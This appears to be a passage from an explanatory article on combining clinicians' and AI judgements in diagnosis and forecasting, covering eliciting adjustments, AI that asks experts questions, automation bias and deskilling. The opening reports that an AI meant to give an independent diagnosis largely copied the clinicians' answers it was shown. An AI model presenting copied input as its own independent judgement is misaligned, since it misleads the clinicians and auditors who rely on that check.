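However, the clinicians who went first pasted their answers into the system, and the AI seems to have copied from them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis, which was meant to be independent, 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first and 3% of the time when the AI had gone first. The trial therefore didn't test what happens when both opinions are independent. A hospital could avoid this copying by running the AI before giving it the clinician's answer.

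Showing an AI a clinician's diagnosis may make the AI more accurate. *Human-AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions*, a trade press report, describes models that improved when they received clinicians' lists of possible diagnoses, especially lists pooled from several clinicians. But an AI that has seen a clinician's diagnosis can no longer independently confirm it.

Another arrangement is to have the person and the AI answer separately, accept their answer if they agree, and have a second person decide if they don't. *Judge first, then ask* describes a 2026 reanalysis of ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. In all ten, keeping the answers independent did better than showing people the AI's recommendation.

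Having a second person decide when the first person and the AI disagree isn't always more accurate than the AI alone. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, each person is right 70% of the time, and all their errors are independent. The first person and the AI are both right in 56% of cases. They disagree in 38%, and the second person gets 70% of those right, for a total of 82.6%. If each person is right only 60% of the time, the total falls to 74.4%, and deferring to the AI is better. People have to be right more than two thirds of the time to improve on this AI, and more often than that if they tend to make the same mistakes as each other or as the AI.

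### Asking for adjustments or observations

When a formula makes the final prediction, its accuracy can depend on what you ask people for. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, compared asking people for their own forecast with asking how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it doesn't have. They proved that asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions if people make random errors, and found support for this in experiments with students and online workers.

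A full forecast mixes the person's private information with their errors in reading the public data. In the shop, the manager's forecast of 150 umbrellas includes 40 sales from the promotion and 10 from misreading the sales history, and the formula can't separate the two. If you ask for an adjustment instead, the manager says 40.

Suppose the effect of the private information varies from case to case with a variance of 1. People's errors in judging that effect have a variance of 0.25, their errors in reading the public data have a variance of 1, and all of these are independent. If people report only their adjustment, it measures the effect with a noise variance of 0.25, and the lowest squared error a formula can achieve is 0.25/1.25 = 0.20. If they report a full forecast, the formula can subtract what the public data predict, but the remaining noise has a variance of 1.25, so the lowest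 error is 1.25/2.25 = 0.56. Asking for the adjustment and asking for the full forecast work equally well if people read the public data without random error.

An adjustment still requires the person to judge how much their information matters. You could instead ask only for the observation, such as whether the patient has a persistent cough, and use a model to estimate its weight from past cases. That would avoid the doctor's errors in weighing the cough, and the 1941 electroshock scale used clinicians' impressions this way. But it works only for observations common enough to have a record. For a rare one, such as a broken leg, the person has to estimate the adjustment.

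You can't always tell from records what people know, so sometimes you have to ask them how they decide. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) proves this limit of records for college advisers, who choose which students to help. If the students they help do well, the help may work for everyone, or the advisers may have known which students would benefit. You can't tell these explanations apart using data on the students, the help and the results, because the advisers' choices also affect the results. Audits of doctors' judgements avoid this problem when the outcome doesn't depend on the judgement.

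### AI that asks before it decides

An AI can also ask an expert for information it lacks. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) proposes training one model that works without an expert's input and another that uses it, along with a rule for when to ask. The AI adds the expert's input to its own evidence, whereas learning to defer hands the whole case to the expert.

A question is worth asking if its value of information is greater than the burden of asking it. In the clinic, asking about the cough is worth nothing for an unflagged patient and 0.125 for a flagged one, because half of flagged patients have no cough and asking saves 0.25 for each of those. If asking is a tenth as burdensome as an unnecessary treatment, the AI should ask about every flagged patient and nobody else.

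People also know things about their aims that the AI can't work out from the case. A patient with a 25% chance of pneumonia should get treatment if a missed case is five times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, but not if it is only twice as bad. Asking how much worse a missed case would be can change the decision without changing the probability. The question matters most when the probability lies between the thresholds for treatment that different people would choose. For a patient with a 2% or 90% chance of pneumonia, the answer would probably make no difference.

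An AI may not be good at asking people for the information it needs. Gilbert + Tobin's *How typos can change your AI medical diagnosis* cites a study by Johri, Rajpurkar and colleagues in which diagnostic accuracy fell, in some cases from 82% to 63%, when the AI had to interview the patient itself. Today's models may do better.

### When the AI has the person's information too

Once the AI receives the notes and uses them well, the clinic's loss falls to 20 and the doctor's knowledge of the cough adds nothing. The clinic then has no reason to consult the doctor for information, at least for patients whose notes are complete, though someone still has to ask about the cough and write it down.

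The doctor may still be useful as an independent check. The AI might misread the notes, or the notes might be about the wrong patient. To catch such mistakes, the doctor needs to look at the patient or the original records, because an AI's summary can repeat the AI's own error. A doctor who catches these mistakes does have information the AI lacks, but it is about the AI's errors rather than about coughs.

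*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, points out that human readers can correct an AI's errors only if they don't make the same ones. People who learned from the same textbooks may well make the same errors, and so may an AI that learned from their diagnoses.

People can be willing to correct an AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision when a wrong first opinion came from an AI rather than a human. But final accuracy was still lower when the AI went first (80.8%) than when a human did (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms than the second readers could correct.

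Checking also takes time. The same study describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, where an AI replaced the second of two radiologists. They found about the same number of cancers, and radiologists did half as many independent readings, but 38% more cases went to arbitration.

### Losing skills and gathering less information

People who usually defer to the AI have less reason to look for information it lacks. In the fact-checking experiment with GPT-4o, where people could search the web, Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident. This can be sensible, since a search is then less likely to change the answer. It becomes a problem if people also stop searching when the AI is confidently wrong, or if the AI depends on notes that people no longer take.

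Skills may decline too. *The give-up reflex*, an anonymous secondary account of research on this, cites a study that, according to its title, found that AI assistance reduces persistence and hurts independent performance. It also cites a 2026 study that found that people can't tell how much they are leaving to AI and rely on it more when rushed. Both findings concern general tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about experienced doctors. The fall in adenoma detection among doctors used to working with an AI is more direct evidence, though something other than their use of AI might have caused it.

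A loss of skill would also weaken people's ability to check the AI independently. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) with and without an AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of inexperienced readers' ratings that called the scan unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Among moderately experienced readers it fell from 60% to 47%, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings. But if experience does protect against this error, a hospital that lets its trainees defer to the AI may end up with nobody able to check it.

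Advice doesn't always leave people worse off. In Blaettchen and Sinchaisri's *Designing Algorithmic Advice for Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, people decided when and how much to charge a vehicle along a route with unpredictable traffic. Precise numerical advice helped most while it was available. Broad advice could lead to better results after the researchers took it away and changed the environment, particularly when people had to work out the logic behind it themselves. So there may be a trade-off between getting the best decisions now and teaching people to make them without help.

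A hospital can guard against both problems by hiding the AI's output on a random sample of cases until the doctor has recorded a judgement. This gives doctors practice and a reason to keep asking patients questions, and it provides the independent judgements that an audit needs. The sample has to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, as in the colonoscopy study, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before the change and 820 after. To protect patients, the doctor can see the AI's output before making the final decision.
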